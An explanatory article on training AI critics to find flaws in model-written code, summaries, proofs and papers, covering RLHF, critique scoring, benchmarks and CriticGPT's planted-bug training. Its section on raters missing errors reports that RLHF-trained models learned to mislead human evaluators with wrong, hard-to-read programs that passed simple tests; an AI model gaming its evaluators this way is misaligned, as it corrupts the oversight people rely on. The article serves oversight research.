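# Training AI critics to find flaws in model-written code, arguments and research

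## What an AI critic is and why human evaluators need one

An AI critic is a language model trained to read a piece of work and describe its flaws in writing. The work may be a Python function, a summary of a news story, a proof or a research paper, and it usually comes from another language model, called the author model. The critic usually writes for a person who has to judge the work and would miss some of its errors alone. Researchers at OpenAI built critics for summaries in 2022 and for code in 2024, and similar models now review software changes on a large scale. The need for critics comes from how companies train chat models.

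### How human ratings shape a chat model

After its initial training on web text, a language model only continues text. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it may supply the right name and then add irrelevant facts about the calendar. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn such a model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model on questions paired with good answers until it can follow a request. Second, they ask people (raters) which of several answers to the same question they prefer, and use these choices to train a reward model. This second network reads a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Third, the chat model writes many answers, the reward model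 scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward model's score of answer $y$ to question $x$. The standard formula, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

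Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training changes $r$ until these probabilities match the raters' choices. The formula has no term for correctness. If 70% of raters prefer a fluent answer with a hidden bug to a plainer answer without one, the best-fitting scores put the buggy answer ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. The last step of RLHF then makes the chat model more likely to give answers like it.

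Developers can do without human raters when a program can check the result, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests. Lambert describes this as the newest stage of training, with RLHF now one component alongside it. Raters still matter where no such check exists.

### When raters cannot see the error

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as the model improves, which makes them harder for the people comparing its answers to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of training when mistakes are hard to notice. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems, and paid people to judge the outputs before and after training. The raters had three minutes per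 question or ten per program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs.

After RLHF, raters approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, while the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, raters' acceptance of the wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. On the passage questions, with a reward model trained on human judgements of the same task, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward signal.

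The models were small, and the raters had limited time. The programming reward was also only a proxy for the raters' judgment, given to any program that passed the two easiest tests because the researchers found that this rule resembled how their raters judged. Raters with an afternoon for each program would presumably do better. But companies collect ratings in bulk, so raters can spend only limited time on each one.

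In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) re-examined ChatGPT training answers that one rater had marked "flawless". They ran CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, on a large subset of these answers. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The fourfold difference overstates how much a written critique helps a reader, because the critic had already picked out the answers behind the 24% as suspect. Even so, a fair number of those "flawless" labels were wrong, and the reward model learns from such labels.

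*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of accurately supervising AI systems' training on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. AI critics are one proposed solution.

### What a critic reads and writes

A critic takes a question and an answer and returns a written critique. CriticGPT's critiques always quote a piece of the answer, comment on what is wrong there, and go on to the next piece. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) write the critic's task as $Q, A \to C$ and distinguish it from $Q, A \to \{\text{Yes}, \text{No}\}$, the task of deciding whether the answer has any flaw. A model that does the yes/no task or returns a number is a judge, and a reward model is one kind of judge. A critique checker, or meta-verifier, reads the question, answer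 and critique and decides whether the critique is valid ($Q, A, C \to \{\text{Yes}, \text{No}\}$).

A judge's score of 3 out of 10 leaves a rater to trust it or start the review from scratch, while a critic's comment on line 14 can be checked directly. However, a model may detect more than it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues compared the two abilities by using each to choose the better of two answers from the same model. On summaries, the yes/no judgements led to better choices than the written critiques, and larger models did not close the gap. On simple addition, the critiques led to better choices. Where this gap exists, a critic will miss some flaws that the same model would have marked down as a judge.

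A test suite also returns only pass or fail, though that result is very reliable for what it ran. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the resulting verdict. The tool establishes only that the verdict follows from the artefact. If the artefact checks one instance of the claim, or a slightly different claim, the verdict can be correct without establishing the author's claim. A critic reads the question as well as the answer, so it can in principle object that the tests miss what the user asked for, though it is more likely to be wrong than a test result.

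### Three comments on one line of Python

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a Python function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer was sound:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A contractor then changed the second line to plant a flaw:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The original line creates a new empty list n times. The altered line creates one empty list and then n references to it. If you call the altered function with n = 3 and add the number 1 to the first list, the 1 appears in all three. Until somebody edits a list, the two versions look the same when printed, and both pass a test that compares the result with three empty lists. A rater who writes a couple of quick tests can miss this sort of error.

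Here is what a critic might write about the altered function:

- **A useful critique** quotes `[[]] * n` and points out that it "creates multiple references to the same list", so that an edit to one list changes them all.
- **A nitpick** objects that the name `n_lists` "is not very descriptive". That may be true, and nobody's program will break because of it.
- **A hallucinated flaw** might read: "When n is 0, this line raises an IndexError." It does not. Python returns an empty list.

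A rater with a Python prompt can check the useful critique and the hallucinated flaw in about a minute each, and the nitpick needs no test. The hallucinated flaw causes harm when the rater doesn't test it, because it sounds like something an experienced programmer would say. It would sound just as plausible about the original, correct function, which the rater might then mark down. A critic that reports more problems will usually catch more real flaws (higher recall) but also report more hallucinated ones (lower precision).

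### The assumption that checking is easier than finding

The method depends on the claim that people can confirm or reject a stated flaw more easily than they can find it unaided. Saunders and colleagues make this claim directly, using bugs in code as their example. Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI papers on critics, also argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding every bug in a codebase, but that checking a possible bug takes much less work once a model has pointed it out.

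Saunders and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Treat the human as a checker with limited time and the model as a searcher without limits. A human who can check whole answers can supervise any task whose solutions are quick to verify, however slow they are to find. When an answer is too long for that, the human can still check one complaint at a time. Let $V(Q, A, C) = 1$ if the human confirms that critique $C$ names a real flaw in answer $A$. A task then has a good answer if

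$$\exists A \;\; \forall C : \; V(Q, A, C) = 0$$

In words, there is an answer against which no critique holds up. Complexity theorists believe that this form covers a larger class of problems than direct checking does, which is why critics look attractive as tasks get harder. The formula assumes that the critic finds a flaw whenever there is one ("for all $C$") and that the human judges every critique correctly ($V$). A real critic writes only a few comments, so although one confirmed comment shows that an answer is flawed, the absence of comments is much weaker evidence that it is correct.

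*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer that found a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that writing the code had taken. The test set included only problems that people had already confirmed, and at low computation budgets performance fell off faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The experiment also measured how much computation a machine needs to find a flaw, whereas the argument for critics depends on a person needing little effort to check the complaint.

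Checking a critic's claim takes little effort for short code, but may take much more for a long proof. "Step 40 does not follow from step 39" takes a second to read, but to confirm it a mathematician may have to rebuild the context of the previous 38 steps. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) allows for proofs whose authors cannot check every step, and offers formal verification, in which software checks a machine-readable version of the proof, as another way to establish that they are correct. The difficulty then lies in the translation, because the formal statement can differ from the theorem the paper claims. Appearance is a poor guide to how well work has been checked. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) ranked three AI-assisted pieces of economic theory by how finished they looked and by how much checking they had been through, and the two rankings differed. Three cases prove little in general,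 but they show how a reader can go wrong. Some flaws also have no single location. McAleese and colleagues note that real bugs can spread over many lines of a program, and that they did not study such cases.

Claims about what an experiment shows are probably the harder case. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. They count drawing conclusions from a research paper as fuzzy, and argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, as when nineteenth-century physicists accepted a light-carrying aether without supporting evidence. Suppose a critic objects that a test of model honesty does not measure honesty. To check this, a reader has to answer the same question the paper set out to answer, so the critique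 saves little work, and any bias in the reader's view of the experiment will also affect how they judge the critique.

Even the numbers in a paper can be slow to check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who only checks that a number appears in the agent's files will miss these errors, so someone has to trace each value to the result it is supposed to describe. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that for some tasks, such as working out how to solve climate change, there may be no form of assistance that is easier to evaluate than the task itself.

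### From summaries to proofs and papers

Work on critics has moved towards these harder cases. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models on human-written critiques of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws, and when human writers had made a summary misleading on purpose, they spotted the intended flaw 45% of the time instead of 27%. CriticGPT followed in 2024. It was trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation and reviewed real ChatGPT code, though the snippets were short and it saw only the question and the answer. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 can read the whole repository and run code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Critics of proofs and papers came in 2025 and 2026,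 with more mixed results. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports that a loop of AI reviewers caught many bugs in machine-written proofs about algorithms, but the proofs that passed were not guaranteed to be correct. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Dycke and Gurevych in which automatic generators of paper reviews were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning.

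## How to score a critique

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to rate several attributes of a critique separately, instead of giving it a single score. Each scale ran from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "I'm unsure". The researchers explain this choice by comparing two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim. The other makes two small, fair criticisms but misses the bug. A score for accuracy would favour the second, although most readers would find the first more useful.

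### What the raters scored

- **Critique-bug inclusion:** did the critique point out one particular bug, which the form described to the rater?
- **Comprehensiveness:** did it leave out any clear and severe problem?
- **Nitpicks:** did it contain at least one?
- **Hallucinated problems:** did it contain at least one "fake problem", as the form put it?
- **Overall helpfulness:** how good was it relative to the other critiques on the screen? The instructions told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks.

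Critique-bug inclusion and comprehensiveness behave like recall. The nitpick and hallucination questions match precision more loosely, because the answer depends only on whether the critique contains at least one nitpick or hallucination. A ten-comment critique gets the same answer whether it has one fake problem or five. Long critiques therefore do badly on these questions even when each comment is fairly reliable. If every comment independently has a 10% chance of being a hallucination, about 34% of four-comment critiques will contain at least one, compared with about 65% of ten-comment critiques.

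McAleese and colleagues showed raters four critiques of the same answer side by side, without telling them which came from a person and which from a model. People use a 1–7 scale differently, so one rater's 5 may be another's 3, but a single rater comparing four critiques at once is more consistent. The researchers therefore counted which critique scored higher, ignoring the size of the gap. Nobody rated their own critiques in the evaluation, since contractors tended to mark their own work generously.

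To turn many such comparisons into one number per critic, the researchers fitted Elo scores, the system that chess uses to rank players. If critic A has score $R_A$ and critic B has score $R_B$, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A's critique is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two critics with equal Elo scores are each expected to win 50% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win for each. A lead of 100 points raises the expected win rate to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. The same curve links a reward model's scores to raters' choices, with a reward lead of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. Elo scores only rank critics relative to each other, so a critic can lead by 100 points and still hallucinate in most of its critiques if the others are worse.

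Raters agreed more about whether a critique had caught the reference bug than about nitpicks, hallucinations or comprehensiveness. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when the form described a known bug. With a description, the rater mostly has to compare two pieces of text. Without one, the rater must first find the program's bugs and then check obscure claims about libraries, and raters will often differ in how much of this they manage. The description may not explain the whole gap, because the sets of code also differed, and the set with the lowest agreement was an unselected sample of poorly rated ChatGPT answers. Raters who agree can also be wrong, since those looking for one known bug may give too little credit to a critique that found another.

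### Why recall alone misleads

Recall is the easiest measure to raise, because a critic that complains about every line will catch nearly every bug. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measures both kinds of error on 114 pairs of small hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The modules in each pair are written to the same specification, but one passes its tests and the other fails them. Twelve language models judged each module separately as "correct" or "buggy" and gave a short reason. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 had slightly better recall than Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, passing 1.8% of the buggy modules as correct compared with Haiku's 2.6%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct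 modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%.

A reviewer that rejects most code will also reject buggy code, whether or not it finds the bug. Mahmud checked the reasons behind all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% named the real defect. The weaker models did worse. For example, Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes an earlier test, CriticBench, for counting a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer is right. A critic's recall should count a flaw as caught only if the critique names that flaw, as critique-bug inclusion does.

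### The base rate

How much damage a given false-alarm rate does depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are flawed. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. It flags 40 of the 50 flawed changes and 95 of the 950 sound ones. That makes 135 flagged changes, of which 40 are flawed, so precision is about 30%. In general, if a share $b$ of the work is flawed, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-alarm rate,

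$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

If 500 of the 1,000 changes were flawed, the same critic would flag 400 flawed changes and 50 sound ones, and its precision would be 89%. Tests that use matched pairs, as Mahmud's does, have this half-and-half mix. The table below shows what the precision of three of Mahmud's models would be if only 5% of modules were buggy and the models' error rates stayed the same.

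| Model | Buggy modules passed | Correct modules rejected | Precision, half buggy | Precision, 5% buggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 98% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 88% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 63% | 8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash caught every bug in the test, but at a 5% base rate of bugs, about 70% of its alarms would be false.

Researchers often merge precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single number, the F1 score:

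$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The critic in the worked example scores 0.43. So does a much more cautious critic that flags only 19 of the 1,000 changes and is right about 15 of them (precision 79%, recall 30%). A variant, $F_\beta$, adds a weight $\beta$ that favours recall when it is above 1 and precision when it is below 1. The choice of score can change rankings a good deal. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 code-review tools by precision, by recall and by three versions of $F_\beta$, and ten of them made the top five on at least one ranking.

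### What a finding is worth

Nothing in an F1 score reflects what a missed bug or a wasted half-hour costs. Trębacz and colleagues put those costs in directly. If a finding has probability $p$ of being correct, its value by their formula is

$$p\,s - c - (1 - p)\,h$$

Here $s$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $c$ is the cost of checking it, which the reader pays either way, and $h$ is the further damage from a false one. They want their code reviewer to report the findings for which this value is highest. Some made-up minutes show how it behaves. Say that checking any finding takes 5 minutes and that a false alarm costs another 10. A serious finding that is as likely to be wrong as right, and that would save an hour if right, is worth

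$$0.5 \times 60 - 5 - 0.5 \times 10 = +20 \text{ minutes}$$

A nitpick that is 90% likely to be true and would save 2 minutes is worth

$$0.9 \times 2 - 5 - 0.1 \times 10 = -4.2 \text{ minutes}$$

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

$$p > \frac{c + h}{s + h}$$

For the serious finding this is 15/70, or about 21%. For the nitpick it is 15/12, which is more than 1, so even a nitpick that is certain to be true wastes the reader's time.

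The formula also separates the two critics that tied on F1. If each real flaw is worth an hour, the noisy critic, which raises 135 alarms, saves $40 \times 60 - 135 \times 5 - 95 \times 10 = 775$ minutes over the 1,000 changes, and the cautious one saves 765. If a flaw is worth two hours, the noisy critic saves nearly twice as much as the cautious one. If it is worth half an hour, the noisy critic loses 425 minutes and the cautious one still saves 315. So whether 30% precision is acceptable depends on how much time each real flaw is worth.

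These calculations treat findings as independent, which probably overrates the noisy critic. People who have just chased three false alarms read the fourth report less carefully, or switch the tool off. Trębacz and colleagues say this is why they accept somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms. The formula is also hard to apply exactly because it requires an estimate of the probability that a finding is correct, and a critic's own stated confidence may be a poor guide. In Mahmud's test, models that answered briefly reported near-certainty but were wrong a sixth to a third of the time.

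### What to test the critic on

Computing recall requires a complete list of the flaws in the work. Computing precision requires judging whether each reported flaw is real, and computing the false-alarm rate requires work known to be sound. No single kind of test material provides all three.

Planted flaws give the closest measure of recall, because whoever planted them knows where they are and can describe them, so anyone can count how many a critic caught. But they differ from the flaws authors make, and can be harder or easier to catch. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to write subtle bugs, which were more severe and harder for people to catch than the bugs raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Automatically planted flaws tend to be too easy. For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud had both a real bug from a language model and a planted one that changed a single operator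 or value. Across the twelve models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a swapped operator is one visible change, whereas a model's own bug sits inside code that looks right.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a far larger gap in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Much of that gap probably has causes other than planting. The planted changes had a median length of 5 lines and the real ones 117. The researchers also labelled the real bugs automatically, treating the lines changed by the fix as the bug, so a line that was only reformatted could count as a flaw the model missed. One of the three researchers works for VibeOps, which makes a review tool, and the experiments used that tool's prompt.

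Planted flaws are much worse for measuring precision, because the original work may already contain errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scores reviewers against 150 planted errors and acknowledges that correctly identifying an error that was already there counts as a false positive.

Natural flaws resemble those in the work the critic will review, but someone has to find them first. McAleese and colleagues point out that their natural bugs were easier for people to spot because a person had already caught each one. Such a set leaves out the flaws that people overlook, which are the main reason for having a critic.

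Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, show that scoring critics against an incomplete list of bugs can greatly understate their precision. They took snapshots of 20 software projects from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked coding agents (models that can read files and run code) to find bugs in the snapshots. No agent's precision against the list exceeded 8.1%. But when a panel of other models tried to demonstrate a sample of the findings on real inputs, it confirmed 84% of those that matched nothing on the list. The researchers graded 180 findings by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases that neither had called inconclusive.

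Most of the "false" findings were therefore real bugs that nobody had fixed yet. It is less clear whether they were worth reporting. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents found would still be unfixed after ten years. Many of them may be closer to nitpicks than to hallucinations, because they are likely to be correct but fixing them would do little good.

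Lists that experts compile have the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues also scored tools on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. Six of the listed issues were missed by all 20 tools, and 41 concerns that were not on the list were raised by at least three tools each. Agreement among three tools doesn't prove that a concern is valid, because tools built on similar models can make the same mistake. Suppose a program has 14 real flaws, of which experts listed 10. A critic makes ten reports: seven identify listed flaws, two identify real flaws that the experts missed, and one is a hallucination. Its measured precision is 70%, but its true precision is 90%. Its measured recall is also 70%, but its true recall is 9 out of 14, or 64%. Measured recall is too high only when the critic is worse at finding the unlisted flaws than the listed ones, which seems likely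 but is not guaranteed.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports no precision for its reviewers because a comment outside the reference list may still be valid. This avoids a misleading number but leaves only recall, which a reviewer can raise by commenting more. Paina and colleagues found that the number of findings an agent reported accounted for most of the difference in recall between agents (a correlation of 0.94).

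The listed flaws can be wrong too. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" modules failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator, and removed them. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs that the models had apparently missed. Paina and colleagues had a model audit their whole list and a person audit 100 entries. Of those 100, the model rejected 17 and the person rejected 12, but they both rejected only six. Their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

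The natural way to measure false alarms is to run the critic on clean copies, meaning work with no planted flaw, but these may still contain flaws that earlier checks missed. All twelve of Mahmud's models rejected one supposedly correct module, which turned out not to match its specification. Research papers are harder to certify as clean, since no test suite shows that a paper is sound. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran AI reviewers on unaltered papers and had judges sort each complaint into confirmed, false or ambiguous. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of complaints that the judges called clearly false, not the share of sound papers that drew a complaint. One reviewer made 106 complaints about 15 unaltered papers and still had a rate of 2.8%. Using that figure as $F$ in the base-rate formula would make the reviewer seem far less likely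 to flag sound papers than it is.

Expert adjudication, where someone checks each report by hand, gives the fairest measure of precision because it can credit a real finding that no list contains. It cannot measure recall, since the experts judge only what the critic wrote. It is also slow, so researchers often hand the job to other models, which have their own biases. Mahmud's two judge models each rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points in one case. A person therefore checked the 50 explanations the judges had marked as spurious, and confirmed 48 of them.

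Zhang and colleagues try an easier substitute, which is to count a comment as useful if the developer then changed the code to address it. Across 11 tools, those whose comments developers acted on more often also tended to be rated more accurate by experts (a rank correlation of 0.69). Most of the paper's authors work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for makers of tools that the benchmark ranks. The measure treats a correct comment that a developer had no time to address the same as a comment the developer rejected as wrong. It also misses any flaw that neither the developer nor the tool noticed.

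## Training a critic on planted flaws and human ratings

Saunders and colleagues trained their 2022 critic by fine-tuning a language model to reproduce human-written critiques of summaries. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert bugs into code and then rank model-written critiques of it, so each rater knew of at least one problem a good critique should mention.

### Learning from written critiques

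Each summary in the 2022 work answered a question about a short story, a Wikipedia entry or a web article. In one example the narrator describes a quiet king who turns out to be "Minecraft Steve", and the question asks for the story's setting. A single model learned five tasks:

| Task | The model reads | The model writes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | the question | a summary | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
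| Say whether it is flawed | question, summary | yes or no | Yes |
| Critique | question, summary | a description of a flaw | The summary should say that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | question, summary, critique | yes or no (is it valid and helpful?) | Yes |
| Refine | question, summary and sometimes a critique | a better summary | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft |

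Most of these tasks start from a model's output, so Saunders and colleagues collected their data in rounds. People first wrote summaries for more than 6,000 questions. A model trained on these wrote new summaries, and people marked which ones had flaws, described the flaws and rewrote the text. Finally the model wrote critiques and people judged them. After each round the researchers trained a model on all the data collected so far to predict what a person had written in response to each input. They used one network for all the tasks, reasoning that the critic would then recognise any mistake that the summariser could.

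The fourth task gave them a way to rank critiques. When the model judges a critique, it assigns a probability to "Yes" and another to "No", and the researchers turned these into a helpfulness score:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The critic needs a filter like this because it always writes a critique, even of a perfect summary. Saunders and colleagues used the score to sort critiques before showing them to people, and to pick the best of several critiques before the model rewrote a summary. Rewriting with a critique appeared to work better than rewriting without one, but only when they picked the critique this way.

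People found this critic's comments helpful more often than those of a general instruction-following model, though much less often than comments by other people. Imitation probably limits the critic, because it learns to overlook the errors that the people writing its examples overlooked. Ranking is easier for people, who only have to recognise the better of several critiques, so training can reward a model for finding a flaw that the rater would not have found alone.

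### How contractors planted the bugs

Each CriticGPT training example began with a real request to ChatGPT and an answer that was mostly Python. A contractor edited the code to add a subtle bug, such as the shared-list bug in the `n_lists` function. The contractor then wrote a description of the bug, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. This description later served as the contractor's own critique.

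Before submitting the bug, the contractor was supposed to run a current critic on the altered code three times and confirm that it missed the bug at least once. If the critic found the bug every time, the contractor had to make it trickier. This filter is fairly weak, because a bug that the critic catches with probability $q$ on each independent run passes with probability $1 - q^3$. A bug that the critic catches four times out of five therefore passes about 49% of the time. The researchers also did not enforce the rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for the research team. They replaced the contractors' critic twice as the models improved, so contractors wrote much of the data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early CriticGPT.

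The same contractor then saw four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each on the attributes described in the previous section and ranked all four by overall quality. Contractors also ranked critiques of some unaltered code. According to the paper, altered answers made up the large majority of the training data, but the totals and averages in its table of text lengths imply a more even split, with about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered.

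### From rankings to a trained critic

A ranking of four critiques gives six pairwise comparisons, so McAleese and colleagues could train a reward model much as ChatGPT's developers do. They trained it to predict the overall quality ranking, using all of the critique comparisons and as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the computing budget allowed.

They then optimised the critic against this reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples outputs, makes those that score better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the model. The critic started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT but was fine-tuned with less compute, and during this stage every prompt was a request for a critique. The finished CriticGPT also uses the reward model in a search for longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues call the version without that search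 "RL only", and they use it for most of their measurements of the effects of training.

### Why planting a bug helps

McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for not relying only on rankings of critiques of unaltered ChatGPT answers. Many answers contain no serious flaw, leaving little to critique. When there is one, raters who have no description of it agree less about the critiques, as the previous section explained. Raters' preferences also depend partly on style. A rater who planted a bug can at least check whether each critique mentions it.

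Harder bugs also make the rankings more informative. Suppose that each of the three model critiques catches the bug with probability $q$, independently. The chance that at least one catches it and at least one misses it is

$$1 - q^3 - (1-q)^3 = 3q(1-q)$$

If three model critiques each have an independent 50% chance of catching the planted bug, there is a 75% chance that some catch it and others miss it. If each has a 90% chance, this falls to 27%. When all three catch the bug, the ranking among them can only reflect other things, such as wording or extra comments. When all three miss it, the contractor's own critique is the only example of one that catches it.

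To test whether planting bugs helps, McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of unaltered code. These critics performed far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less often on unaltered code, which produced a worse reward model. The evidence is weaker than for the paper's main results, because GPT-4 judged the critics instead of people and the paper gives no figures for the gap. The experiment also removes both the description of the bug and the guarantee that the code has one, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

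Another comparison separates the effect of the critique data from that of the amount of training. The researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on a subset of the usual ChatGPT data for about as long as they had trained CriticGPT. The RL-only critic had higher precision and recall than this model on natural bugs. Training on critique comparisons therefore helped the model find bugs more than a similar amount of ordinary chat training did.

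McAleese and colleagues also trained critics of different sizes, with between one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute and the full amount, and compared each with an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques. The trained critics missed planted bugs much less often. Larger ChatGPT models missed fewer bugs than smaller ones, and by extending that trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match the trained critic.

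The researchers call this a naive extrapolation. Matching the largest critic would take a model bigger than any in the experiment. The factor of 30 also covers only the rate of missed bugs, and those bugs came from the same planting process as the training data. On natural bugs, the RL-only critic could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, although it made fewer false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues attribute the lower comprehensiveness to the critic's greater caution and smaller training budget. So the factor of 30 is not a general measure of how much better the critic became at review.

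### How planted bugs and rankings can mislead

Bugs that contractors plant differ from those that models write by accident, and the researchers list this as a key limitation. Relative to ChatGPT, the RL-only critic did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Similarly, raters preferred the full CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural ones. Part of that drop arose because people found the natural bugs in this test easier and so wrote better critiques of them.

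The contractors' edits could also have left traces that a model might learn to spot without understanding the bug. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with model size, which suggests the edits left no simple giveaway. Critics also did not depend on whatever cues the classifiers used. Among the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

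Contractors tended to rate their own critiques generously. The evaluation avoided this bias, but the training data still contained it. Three of the six comparisons in each ranking involve the contractor's own critique, so the bias can affect up to half of what the reward model learns from. Its effect is often useful, because the contractor's critique does describe a real bug.

However, those critiques were also short, averaging 126 tokens (word fragments), compared with 310 for the model critiques of altered code. A reward model trained on inflated ratings may also learn to favour short critiques about one problem. The RL-only critic was more concise and more cautious than ChatGPT, which fits this explanation, but the raters' instructions to favour concise critiques could have had the same effect.

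The reward model predicts a critique's overall ranking, not just whether it caught the bug, so style and anything else that improves a rater's general impression can also raise the reward. No experiment in the paper isolates this effect, but one published sample shows what it might look like. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the code checked only how the path begins, so a directory with a similar name would pass. It then warned that opening the file in read mode could "create unintended vulnerabilities". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstates the severity of some issues in this sample. Training reduced nitpicks and hallucinated flaws compared with ChatGPT, but a rater who sees a real security hole at the top of a critique will probably still rank it highly, which also rewards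 the exaggerated warnings below it.

### Models that plant the flaws

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant flaws. These flaws would plausibly resemble a model's own mistakes more closely than the ones contractors write. Several groups tried versions of this in 2025 and 2026, mainly on mathematics and on questions about documents, where a program can more easily confirm that a planted flaw is real.

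*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports poor results from simply asking a model to insert errors. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, insert errors into correct solutions and then critique and correct them, and they trained the same model on the results. When asked to critique a solution, sometimes its own, and produce a correct one, the model succeeded 53.0% of the time before this training and 49.0% after.

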